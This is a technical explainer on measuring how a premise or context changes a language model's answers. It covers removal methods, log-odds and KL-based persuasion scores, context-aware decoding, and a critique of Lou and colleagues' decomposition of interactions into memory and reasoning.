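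Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing text. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify sentences, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. The two best methods were replacing each word with a placeholder and blocking the model's attention to it. Deleting words did up to 4.72 percentage points worse than the better of these, and replacing their internal vectors with zeros did up to 10.45 points worse.

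Hase and colleagues nearly eliminated these differences by including shortened inputs in the training data, which lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points. This is a good remedy when building a classifier, but it is less useful for studying a finished language model, because further training changes the model.

The problem should also be milder when an experimenter deletes a whole premise. Taking out half the words at random usually ruins a sentence, but deleting a premise can leave ordinary English, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". BERT was trained on text with placeholders, which may explain why placeholders worked so well with BERT. Most models that generate text had no such training, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to them.

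| Method | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the premise | The question alone | Words may lose their meaning, and the prompt becomes shorter |
| Mask it | A placeholder or neutral vector for each word | The model may never have seen such an input |
| Block attention to it | The full prompt, with later words unable to draw on the premise | It requires access to the model's internals, and information may get through by another route |
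| Replace it with an unrelated sentence | A grammatical prompt of similar length | The new sentence has effects of its own |
| Replace it with a premise that supports another answer | A prompt that makes sense but implies something else | The result depends on both premises |

Lou and colleagues use two of these methods. They delete the premise for the no-premise run, and they mask individual words with neutral vectors when they calculate interactions.

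Partial blocking can leave much of a text's effect in place. Kukreja and colleagues placed irrelevant text before a question, which reduced the logit of the correct answer. Their models predict the answer from the last position in the prompt. Stopping that position from drawing directly on the irrelevant text in the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. When they instead replaced the outputs of the attention heads in those layers with the ones they would have had without the irrelevant text, they recovered 41% to 90% of the reduction. The text had already affected the computation in other ways, which blocking one route did not undo.

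Covert and colleagues argue that, in theory, only one removal method is consistent with the rules of probability. It averages the model's predictions over everything the missing part might have been, weighting each possibility by how likely it is given the rest. For Emily's prompt, this would mean running the model with Caren as a nurse, a driver, a teacher and so on, and averaging the probabilities of "teacher". The weights are hard to get right, though. Hase and colleagues tried a version in which a language model proposed the missing words, and it was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

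### Which assumptions can be tested

The assumption that the question can't be answered without the premise is the easiest to check, since the no-premise run gives most of the evidence. If "Berlin" scores far above "Munich" and "Hamburg" without the premise, the assumption fails. A low score is weaker evidence that it holds, because the model may tend to refuse, or it may have memorised a relevant fact that only becomes useful once the premise is there, as with Anna in Paris.

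To check the second assumption, people can read the shortened prompts and reject those with dangling pronouns, references to missing passages or a changed meaning. The experimenter can also remove the premise in several ways and see whether the effect stays about the same. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations (2026)* describes a medical model that became more likely to label scans "healthy" when someone hid unimportant regions, even though the tumours were still visible. It measures this bias by the shift in predictions across a set of inputs. The experimenter can run a similar check on prompts by deleting sentences that no answer depends on and seeing whether the answers shift in one direction, for instance towards refusals.

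An experimenter can test whether the premise's whole effect is reasoning by adding a control premise that supports no answer. "Tom works as a teacher" has the same form as the premise about Caren and contains the target word, but gives no information about Emily or her colleagues. If it raised the score for "teacher" by 2, at least that much of the original 5.14 could have come from copying or from the sentence's form. As a related precaution, Lou and colleagues average over ten versions of each prompt with different names, wording and irrelevant details, and don't count differences between the versions as reasoning. But most of the versions they print still contain the word "teacher", so the average doesn't remove the effect of copying it.

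The difference depends heavily on the choice of control. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8. The last column below shows 4.8 minus the effect of each possible control.

| Control text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Effect of the real premise after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 3.0 |
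| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 5.0 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 5.9 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 7.1 |

The same premise has a measured effect of 3.0 against one control and 7.1 against another. Of the four controls, the sentence about France best matches the premise's form and topic, but it probably also helps the model recall the fact, so subtracting its effect may remove too much. The sentences about computers make the premise look more useful than it is, because the comparison also counts the loss that irrelevant text causes. In the attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues examined, irrelevant text lowered support for the correct answer mainly by weakening what the question's own words contributed.

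The assumption that memory contributes the same amount in both runs is the hardest to test, because whenever the premise is in the prompt, the score combines m′ with any reasoning from the premise. Separating the two requires changing what the model remembers, for example by using invented names or by teaching the fact to a copy of the model. Trinh and colleagues' extra training approximates the second option, but training can also change other things, including how readily the model uses its prompt.

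## How should the change between the two runs be scored?

Even if the premise affects only reasoning, the size of its effect depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a premise raises the probability of the target word by 0.09. The table shows this rise from three starting probabilities, using natural logarithms.

| Probability, no-premise run → full run | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
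|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The choice of scale can change which of two premises has the larger effect. If one premise raises the target word's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and another raises it from 0.40 to 0.60, the second has the larger effect in probability (0.20 against 0.09), but the first has the larger effect in log-odds (2.40 against 0.81). Both results are correct because the scales measure different things. The change in probability is how much more often the model would produce the word when sampling from its output probabilities. The change in log-odds is how strongly the premise favours the word, whatever its starting probability.

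Log-odds can make a trivial change look important. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still almost never produce it, but its log-odds rise by 4.61, more than the 4.39 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.90. A few prompts like this can dominate an average.

### What counts as no interaction

The interaction term is zero when the premise adds the same amount with or without the memory, but what counts as "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with only the memory and 0.30 with only the premise. If the interaction is zero, each scale implies a different probability for the target with both.

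| Scale | If there is no interaction | Probability with both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Each adds 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | Each multiplies the odds by 3.86 | 0.62 |
| Log-probability | Each multiplies the probability by 3 | 0.90 |

If the model actually gives 0.56, memory and the premise reinforce each other on the probability scale but partly replace each other on the other two scales. The choice of scale also changes the result for the "separate" case in the earlier table of four scores. There the premise added 6 in log-odds with or without the memory. In probability, it added 0.86 without the memory and 0.72 with it, so memory and the premise look partly redundant.

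Bayes' rule gives a good reason to score the change in log-odds. Independent pieces of evidence for a claim multiply its odds, so a model that combined them perfectly would show no interaction in log-odds. Adding changes in log-odds also never produces an impossible probability, whereas adding the increases in probability would predict 1.30 if the memory and the premise each raised the target from 0.10 to 0.70. But a remembered fact and a premise are often not independent, since both may come from the same Wikipedia article.

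Some conclusions hold on every scale that gives a higher probability a higher score. In the "complementary" case, adding the premise left the score unchanged without the memory and raised it with the memory. Both results hold on any such scale, so the interaction is always positive.

### Scoring every answer at once

A score based on one target word misses changes in the probabilities of other words. If the target is "teacher", the score would stay the same even if a premise moved 30% of the probability from "nurse" to "lawyer". Counting how often the model's top answer changes also misses large shifts, since added text could cut an answer's probability from 95% to 51% and leave it on top.

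Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare the probabilities of all possible answers. They call the added text a context, c, and define its persuasion score for a question q as

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the change in each answer's log-probability, weighting each answer by its probability with the context. It is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise.

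The susceptibility score measures how easily contexts in general move the answer to a question. It is the average persuasion score over contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q)

This equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Du and colleagues tested both scores on 122 relations, such as "capital of", from a database of facts. For each relation they took 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and built 600 contexts, six mentioning each entity. Some contexts stated an answer plainly, some stated it with a word like "definitely", and some denied it. The questions were open ("What is the capital of Slovenia?") or closed ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"). They ran six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and used next-token probabilities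 in place of whole answers.

Contexts that mentioned the entity in the query were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't for 95–100% of the open queries, depending on the model, and for 83–100% of the closed ones. Familiarity had a less consistent effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the closed ones. This fits the idea that a model with a stronger memory is harder to persuade, but many relations showed no significant difference.

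A check on the persuasion score gave weaker results. In the same model, Du and colleagues compared contexts that got the model to give the context's answer with contexts that didn't change its original answer. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores for only 59% of open queries and 34% of closed ones.

One likely reason is that KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, but not which answer gains. If "teacher", "nurse", "lawyer" and "driver" each start at 0.25, a premise that puts all the probability on "teacher" scores 1.39, and so does one that puts it all on "nurse". The score is also a poor guide to whether the top answer changes. A context that moves two answers from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% changes the top answer but scores less than 0.001, while one that makes the model much surer of its original answer can score highly. Du and colleagues suspect that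 closed questions have a further problem, because particular words in a context may push the model towards "Yes" or "No" whatever the context means.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM (2025)* instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is always finite and gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, but it also doesn't show the direction of the change.

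### The baseline in the persuasion score

Du and colleagues define p(a | q) as an average of the answer probabilities over contexts, although the term looks like the no-premise run. In their experiments, they weight all sampled contexts equally. A made-up example with two contexts and two possible answers shows why the difference matters.

| Input | "Ljubljana" | "Oz" | KL from the bare question | KL from the average |
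|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | not applicable |
| With an irrelevant context | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.29 |
| With "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Average of the two contexts | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |

The irrelevant context changes nothing, but it scores higher against the average than the relevant context does, because the relevant context has pulled the average away from the result for the bare question. If every context moved the model to "Oz" by the same amount, all the scores against the average would be zero.

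The distortion should be milder in Du and colleagues' data, where only 1% of the contexts mention any given entity. The average there mostly reflects sentences of the same form about other entities, so it is a reasonable control for sentence form, and arguably a better one than an empty prompt. But the result then measures how much a context differs from the others in the sample, so it depends on the sample.

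The bare question is the right baseline for a two-run comparison, but the average KL divergence from it is no longer a mutual information. It equals the susceptibility score plus the KL divergence of the average answer distribution from the bare-question distribution, so it is never smaller than the susceptibility score. In the example, the average divergence is 0.68 and the susceptibility score is 0.28.

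### Movement towards a chosen answer

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, restore the direction and use the bare question as the baseline. The experimenter chooses a target distribution T, usually one with all the probability on a single answer. The targeted persuasion score is

targeted persuasion = W(no-premise run, T) − W(full run, T)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Movement is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves, and the experimenter sets the distance between each pair of answers. A positive score means the context brought the model closer to the target.

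In the basic version, moving probability from any other answer to the target counts as a distance of 1 per unit of probability. A run's distance to the target is then one minus the target's probability, so the score is the target's probability in the full run minus its probability in the no-premise run. This is the plain change in probability, which is 0.09 for every row of the first table.

The other versions of the score are more informative when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9 and a review moves the model from being certain of 3 to being certain of 7, the score is 4/9, or 0.44, while the basic score is zero because the probability of 9 hasn't changed. For answers in words, they base the cost on how similar the meanings are.

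On 500 questions about official languages, the basic score was generally higher when Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct switched to the context's false answer, as it should be. But some contexts scored highly without changing the model's top answer.

Nguyen and colleagues gave four Qwen models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film, and moved the negative one through all ten positions. The distance-based score showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. The ratings the models produced didn't show this pattern.

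In another test, the 7-billion-parameter model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left–right scale. Adding detailed definitions moved its placements closer to the experts' by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones, where 1 is the full range of the scale. Individual placements moved in both directions, so an average near zero didn't mean that the definitions had no effect.

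The score needs a finite list of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple choice better than free text. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues read only the next token, so two answers that begin with the same token would get the same credit. Because the experimenter chooses the costs, two people could get different scores from the same pair of runs.

### A faster estimate of susceptibility

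Du and colleagues' susceptibility score requires hundreds of runs per question. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, estimate it without any contexts. They treat adding a context as a small change to the vectors that represent the question inside the model, and calculate how sharply the answer probabilities respond to small changes in those vectors:

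Fisher susceptibility(q) = Σₐ p(a | q) · ‖gradient of log p(a | q)‖²

The gradient gives the response to a small change in each direction. The derivation replaces the average over contexts with the bare question. It also assumes that contexts shift the vectors equally in all directions, an assumption that Liu and colleagues admit has no theoretical motivation.

The estimate was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its rank correlation with the sampled score was 0.76 for open questions and 0.47 for closed ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Across 14 models, the correlation on closed questions never exceeded 0.47. Real entities were slightly less susceptible than invented ones under the sampled score, but the fast estimate showed no difference. This discrepancy is probably a fault of the approximation, because adding a sentence that names the entity isn't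 a small change in a random direction. The estimate is therefore a poor choice for studying whether memory resists a premise, though it may be adequate for roughly ranking open questions.

### Using the subtraction to steer the output

The same subtraction can change what a model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted their memory. One LLaMA model still said that Argentina had won two World Cups after reading a document that listed three wins. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document at every step and picks the next word from

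softmax[ (1 + α) · logit with context − α · logit without context ]

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The expression in brackets equals the logit with the document in context plus α times the difference between the runs, so the method measures the document's effect and amplifies it. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary output. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for cases where the document conflicts with the model's memory.

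The NQ-Swap test replaces the answer in a document with a random name and counts that name as correct. LLaMA-30B's score on this test rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its score on the unaltered questions rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Two FLAN-T5 models, which had already been trained on the unaltered questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points on them.

The log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one shows when the method fails. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the pairwise log-odds in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. If it is s₀ without the context and s₁ with it, the steered value is s₁ + α(s₁ − s₀). Here are three made-up cases with α = 1, where a positive number favours the right answer.

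| Case | s₀ | s₁ | Steered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context corrects an outdated memory | −3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| The context is wrong and the memory is right | 3 | −0.5 | −4 |
| The context weakens a right answer without overturning it | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |

The first case is the one Shi and colleagues had in mind. In the last case, both runs favour the right answer, but the steered output is still wrong. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a real example. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding changed this to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

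A fixed adjustment strength α can overcorrect when memory and context agree, so later methods vary it. AdaCAD sets α at each step from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, and *CoCoA (2025)* adds measures of confidence. Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on questions sorted by what each model already knew. The table gives the percentage of exactly matching answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

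| Method | Memory wrong, context right | Memory right, context wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 89.50 | 1.00 | 86.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 25.75 | 0.25 | 36.25 |
| AdaCAD | 81.25 | 0.75 | 82.25 |
| CoCoA | 26.50 | 0.25 | 30.75 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 85.75 | 15.75 | 88.25 |

Their own method moves back towards the no-context run when that run is more confident. It recovers some of the answers that a false context would have overwritten, but still gets most of them wrong.

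Context-aware decoding does badly here even when the context is right, which seems to contradict the 2023 results. Part of the drop comes from the strict scoring, because the method often made Qwen stop early and write "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". The newer model also followed a correct context almost 90% of the time without help, so the method had little room to improve it. Tao and Agrawal similarly found little need to combine the two runs, since choosing between them at each step was usually enough.

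A large difference between the runs can come from a false context as easily as from a true one. Amplifying that difference makes the model follow the context more closely, whether or not the model has reasoned from that context.

### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the premise favour this answer? | Change in log-odds | The probability in each run |
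| How much more often will the model give this answer? | Change in probability | How the model picks its words |
| Does the premise favour this answer over a particular rival? | Change in pairwise log-odds | The rival and why it was chosen |
| Did the premise change anything at all? | KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence from the bare question | The top answers before and after |
| Did ratings or similar answers move towards a target? | Distance-based targeted persuasion score | The list of answers and the costs |
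| How easily do contexts move this question? | Sampled susceptibility score | The contexts, and how many mention the entity |

The two raw probabilities are the most useful thing to publish, because a reader can calculate any of the single-target scores from them. An experimenter who claims that memory and the premise interact should check the sign of the interaction in both probability and log-odds. If the signs differ, the experimenter needs to state which scale the claim is about.

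## How does the decomposition into word interactions work, and do its findings hold up?

To find out which words of the question produce the two numbers in their split, Lou and colleagues broke both numbers into interactions, the contributions of particular groups of words. They then labelled each interaction as memory or reasoning. Their main findings come from these labelled interactions, so the findings depend on more assumptions than the subtraction does.

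### From masked prompts to interactions

Lou and colleagues choose ten words in each question and run the model with every possible combination of them masked, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the question. They mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a neutral one. "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a" has exactly ten words, so when all ten are masked, only the full stop is left. In longer questions, some words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, stay visible in every version.

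Two words are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an experimenter can mask only "colleague" and "Caren", and the prompt has no premise. Here are invented log-odds scores for "teacher":

| Words present | Score for "teacher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −6 |
| "colleague" only | −5 |
| "Caren" only | −5 |
| Both | −3 |

Either word alone raises the score by 1, from −6 to −5. If the two effects added up, the score with both words would be −4. It is −3, and the extra 1 is the pair's AND interaction. This is the same calculation used earlier for memory and premise: −3 − (−5) − (−5) + (−6) = 1.

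For a set S of any number of words, the formula is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible, and |S| is the number of words in S. Lou and colleagues call |S| the interaction's order, so a single word counts as an interaction of order one. The alternating signs remove the contributions of smaller groups of words.

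Some words can stand in for each other. In a sentence about a girl who is "happy" and "excited", either word is enough to show that the sentence is positive. Suppose the score is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both. AND interactions need three numbers to describe this: 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, to correct the double counting. A single OR interaction of 1, which applies when at least one of the words is present, does the same job. Its formula masks words where the AND formula reveals them:

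I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(all chosen words except T), summed over every subset T of S

Both descriptions fit the four scores perfectly, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing between them. Lou and colleagues divide every score into one part for the AND formula and another for the OR formula, using a computer to search for the division that minimises the total size of all the interactions, ignoring signs. With ten words there are 1,023 possible AND interactions and as many OR interactions, but only 1,024 scores to fit, so the set they report is one of many that would fit equally well, selected by this rule.

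### What the matching and sparsity theorems guarantee

Lou and colleagues base their claim that the explanation is faithful on two theorems from earlier papers. Under the matching theorem, the score of any masked version equals a constant plus the sum of the interactions that its visible words trigger. The constant is the score with every chosen word masked. In the example with "colleague" and "Caren", this gives −6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −3.

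The theorem that the interactions together reproduce the model's scores is an algebraic identity. Its proof rearranges sums and uses no fact about language models, so it would work equally well for 1,024 random numbers. The theorem doesn't show that the model works by combining these groups of words, and it provides no evidence about whether a given group reflects memory or reasoning.

The sparsity theorem makes a more substantial claim, which is that few interactions are large. Of the 2ⁿ possible interactions among n words, the number larger than a threshold τ grows roughly as n^κ/τ, where κ has been between 0.9 and 1.2 in practice. The theorem requires three conditions:

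- Interactions among extremely many words have no effect.
- The average score falls steadily as the experimenter masks more words.
- The fall isn't too abrupt. For example, if half of the visible words remain, the prompt must keep at least a fixed fraction of its average advantage over the fully masked one.

Lou and colleagues report that most networks meet these conditions, but the no-premise run may not. Without the premise, nothing in the question specifically supports "teacher", so masking a word could raise the score for "teacher" as easily as lower it. They also found interactions of all orders in this run, which has only ten words to mask. That fits poorly with the condition that the largest groups have no effect.

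The measurements are better evidence for sparsity than the theorem is. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) masked words in sentences given to OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. They could approximate its scores on all the masked versions using only the 50 to 200 strongest interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives the usual number as 50 to 150 per prompt. Random numbers would not compress like this, so the models respond to masked prompts in a fairly regular way.

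That finding still concerns scores on masked prompts, most of which look nothing like ordinary text. At least half of the ten words are missing in 638 of the 1,024 versions, so the earlier doubts about unfamiliar inputs apply more strongly here than to deleting a whole premise.

Lou and colleagues conclude that the two theorems justify treating the labelled effects as the basic inference patterns a model uses. Later work on interactions has been more cautious. According to *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), the matching theorem only "partially guarantees" that an interaction can roughly represent an inference pattern.

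### How an interaction becomes memory or reasoning

To label the interactions, Lou and colleagues calculate each one for the question alone, for the complete prompt, and for an average over ten versions of the complete prompt that they regard as logically equivalent. They base the labels on two axioms:

- Condition dependence: reasoning effects exist only when the premise is present. If the prompt is the question alone, they are all zero.
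- Variable independence: logically equivalent prompts have the same reasoning effects and the same stable memory effects. If one version's score differs from the average, the difference comes from irrelevant details.

Foundational memory is the stable part. It covers common facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, and any other pattern that appears when the model sees only the question. Chaotic memory is the reaction to irrelevant details. For example, adding "John likes singing" to a prompt about whose daughter Tina is shouldn't change the answer, so any change would count as chaotic memory.

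The formulas for each set of words S are

foundational memory(S) = I(S, question alone)

chaotic memory(S) = I(S, complete prompt) − I(S, average of versions)

reasoning effect(S) = I(S, average of versions) − I(S, question alone)

The three add up to I(S, complete prompt), so every interaction in the full run splits completely into memory and reasoning.

However, the axioms allow other splits. Suppose the premise about Caren activates something the model learned in training about people who work with teachers, and this raises an interaction by 1. An experimenter could count that 1 as foundational memory that appears only with the premise, and subtract it from the reasoning effect. Both axioms would still hold, because the reasoning effect would still be zero without the premise and equal across the ten versions. The formulas rule this out only because they fix foundational memory at its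 no-premise level, which is the earlier assumption that memory contributes the same amount in both runs. The SJTU XAI Lab, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University group behind the method, states as fact on the paper's project page that the question can't be answered without the premise, but the paper only assumes this.

The second axiom also depends on the ten versions being equivalent, and some aren't. One original premise is that Julia is having a birthday party, and the question ends just before the name of the person Anna plans to visit. A supposed paraphrase of the premise is "Anna is invited by Julia", which is a much better reason to expect Anna to visit Julia. If the model gives "Julia" a higher probability as a result, the formulas count part of this sensible increase as chaotic memory.

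Lou and colleagues then sort the reasoning effects by how they change the memory effects. In the table, memory is the sum of foundational and chaotic memory, and the numbers are invented.

| Type | Definition | Memory | Reasoning effect | Final interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | Same sign as memory | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Eliminated | Opposite sign, no larger than memory | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
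| Reversed | Opposite sign, larger than memory | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The terms "eliminated" and "enhanced" are easy to misread. An interaction that shrinks from 1 to 0.95 counts as eliminated, although 95% of it remains. An enhanced interaction can make the right answer less likely, because a negative effect that becomes more negative also counts as enhanced.

### The part of the premise effect outside the interactions

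The formulas leave out part of the premise's effect. Lou and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their equations. Adding the premise "Caren works as a teacher" to the two-word example, with only AND interactions, shows this omission. The scores are again invented, and there is only one version of the prompt, so there are no chaotic effects.

| | Without the premise | With the premise | Change |
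|---|---|---|---|
| Score, neither word visible | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| Score, "colleague" only | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| Score, "Caren" only | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| Score, both words visible | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Interaction: "colleague" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction: "Caren" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction: both words | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The premise raises the score for "teacher" from −3 to 2, so the premise effect is 5. The reasoning effects are the changes in the three interactions, which sum to only 1. The other 4 comes from the constant, which rises from −6 to −2.

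In general, if c is the constant without the premise and c′ is the constant with it, then

premise effect = sum of reasoning effects + sum of chaotic effects + (c′ − c)

According to the appendix on experimental details, the ten masked words all come from the question, and everything else in the prompt stays constant. The premise is therefore visible in all 1,024 versions of the full prompt, and c′ is the score for "teacher" after "Caren works as a teacher" followed by ten blanks. If masking also hid the premise, the last term would vanish, because both constants would then come from prompts with almost nothing in them.

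With the question masked, the model has nothing to apply the premise to, so a rise in the constant would come mostly from copying "teacher" or from a general expectation of words about jobs. Excluding that rise from the reasoning effects may be an improvement on plain subtraction, which counts copying as reasoning. But Lou and colleagues present the interactions as a finer division of the whole premise effect, which is 5 here, and the interactions cover only 1 of the 5. The paper doesn't report the constants, so a reader can't tell how large the missing part was in the real experiment.

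Masking the premise's words as well would restore the missing part. But an interaction that consists only of the word "teacher" in the premise can't exist without the premise, so the formulas would count all of it as reasoning, including the effect of copying.

The same gap affects the second axiom. Lou and colleagues equate the sum of the chaotic effects with the difference between one version's score and the average. This is true only if every version has the same constant, which is unlikely when one premise contains the word "teacher" and another is "Caren teaches students".

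### The 2024 experiment

Lou and colleagues made nine variants of each of their ten hand-written prompts. Two added irrelevant details, two paraphrased the premise, and five changed a name or an object. They tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now several generations old. Each prompt took 1,024 runs for the question alone and 10,240 for the complete prompt and its nine variants, so testing all ten prompts took more than 110,000 runs per model.

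The reasoning share, used to compare models, is the total size of the reasoning effects, ignoring signs, divided by the total size of all the foundational, chaotic and reasoning effects. The chaotic share is the same ratio with the chaotic effects on top.

| Model | Reasoning share (± standard deviation) | Chaotic share (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 39.12% ± 7.04 | 7.37% ± 3.65 |
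| LLaMA-7B | 42.82% ± 3.30 | 7.57% ± 2.73 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.24% ± 7.09 | 7.81% ± 4.00 |

They conclude that all three models do substantial in-context reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo the most, and that the low chaotic shares are a sign of good quality. If the standard deviations describe variation over the ten prompts, the models' reasoning shares differ by only 1.0 to 1.9 standard errors. This is weak evidence for any ranking, although comparing the models prompt by prompt might strengthen it.

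The reasoning share also isn't a share of the score. In the two-word example, the memory effects have a total size of 3 and the reasoning effects a total size of 1. The reasoning share is therefore 25%, even though the premise raises the probability of "teacher" from 5% to 88%. Suppose a different premise doesn't change the constant or the pair's interaction, but raises the effect of "colleague" from 1 to 2 and lowers that of "Caren" from 1 to 0. The final score stays at −3, so the premise has no effect on the answer, but the reasoning share is 2/(3 + 2) = 40%, slightly higher than OPT-1.3B's.

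There is also no good basis yet for comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo's 45.24% with the other two figures, because Lou and colleagues don't explain how they masked its words. The masking method replaces embeddings, which requires access to a model's internals, and OpenAI has not released this model's weights. In describing their equipment, Lou and colleagues mention only publicly available pre-trained models running on an Nvidia chip, which can't describe GPT-3.5-Turbo. They may have put a placeholder into the text, much as Shen and colleagues used OPT's padding token, which normally fills empty space. If so, the three models received different kinds of masked prompt, and how an experimenter removes words can change the result considerably.

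When given only the question, the models had interactions of every order, including high-order ones, which involve large groups of words. Adding the premise mostly eliminated memory effects, especially those of high order, and enhanced or reversed a small number of low-order ones. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the model using the premise to filter out irrelevant memories. They add that high-order interactions generalise less well to new data, so losing them should make the model's inference clearer.

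Lou and colleagues also used the method to look for a faulty pattern in a single prompt. Its premise is that Peter is a pianist, and the question is about Emily, his apprentice, who practises with him every day. The model correctly predicts that Emily plays the piano. The interaction between "Emily" and "plays" contributed strongly to the prediction of "piano", and 76% of its effect was foundational memory. They conclude that the model had wrongly learned to associate these two words with the piano. To exploit this, they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, and the model answered "violin".

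The 76% may indicate that the model relied on something other than the premise, but replacing "Emily" with "Joshua Bell" doesn't confirm this. A model that has memorised who Joshua Bell is would probably answer "violin" whatever it had associated with Emily, so the result mainly shows that a strong memory can override a premise. A better test would replace "Emily" with other ordinary first names. If the association belongs to the name, the score for "piano" should then fall.

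### How much could be noise?

A reasoning share of about 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what share a premise would score if it involved no reasoning. The following calculations are not in the paper. They ignore chaotic effects and assume, as Lou and colleagues do, that the interactions in the no-premise run are the memory effects.

| What the premise does to the interactions | Reasoning share |
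|---|---|
| Leaves them unchanged | 0% |
| Halves every one | 33% |
| Erases every one | 50% |
| Replaces them with unrelated random values of the same spread | 59% |
| Reverses the sign of every one | 67% |

If the premise erases an interaction of size 1, the reasoning effect is −1, equal in size to the memory effect, so the share is 50%. In the random case, if the interactions follow a normal distribution and the premise replaces each one with an independent draw from it, the difference between the two draws has a spread √2 times that of one draw, so the share is √2/(1 + √2), about 59%.

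Leaving the chaotic effects out of the reported totals gives the models reasoning shares of about 42%, 46% and 49%. All three are below 59%, so the interactions with the premise somewhat resemble those without it, rather than being unrelated noise. But the share for GPT-3.5-Turbo, supposedly the strongest reasoner, is within a point of what would result if the premise removed every interaction. A higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean more or better reasoning.

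Noise can also make reasoning appear to cancel memory. If an interaction is unusually large in the no-premise run, part of its size is probably due to noise, so it will usually be closer to zero in the full run. This is regression to the mean. The formulas subtract the no-premise interaction from the full-run one, so the shrinkage appears as a reasoning effect with the opposite sign to memory.

If the interactions were purely random, the new value would have the opposite sign half of the time, and otherwise would be equally likely to be larger or smaller than the old one. So 50% of the interactions would count as reversed, 25% as eliminated and 25% as enhanced, and "reasoning" would oppose "memory" in three cases out of four.

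Averaging makes the imbalance worse, because Lou and colleagues average the interactions over ten versions of the complete prompt but take the no-premise interactions from a single version. Averaging ten independent random values reduces their spread to about a third, so chance effects shrink in the complete-prompt interactions but not in the no-premise ones. If the interactions were random, "reasoning" would then oppose "memory" in about 90% of them.

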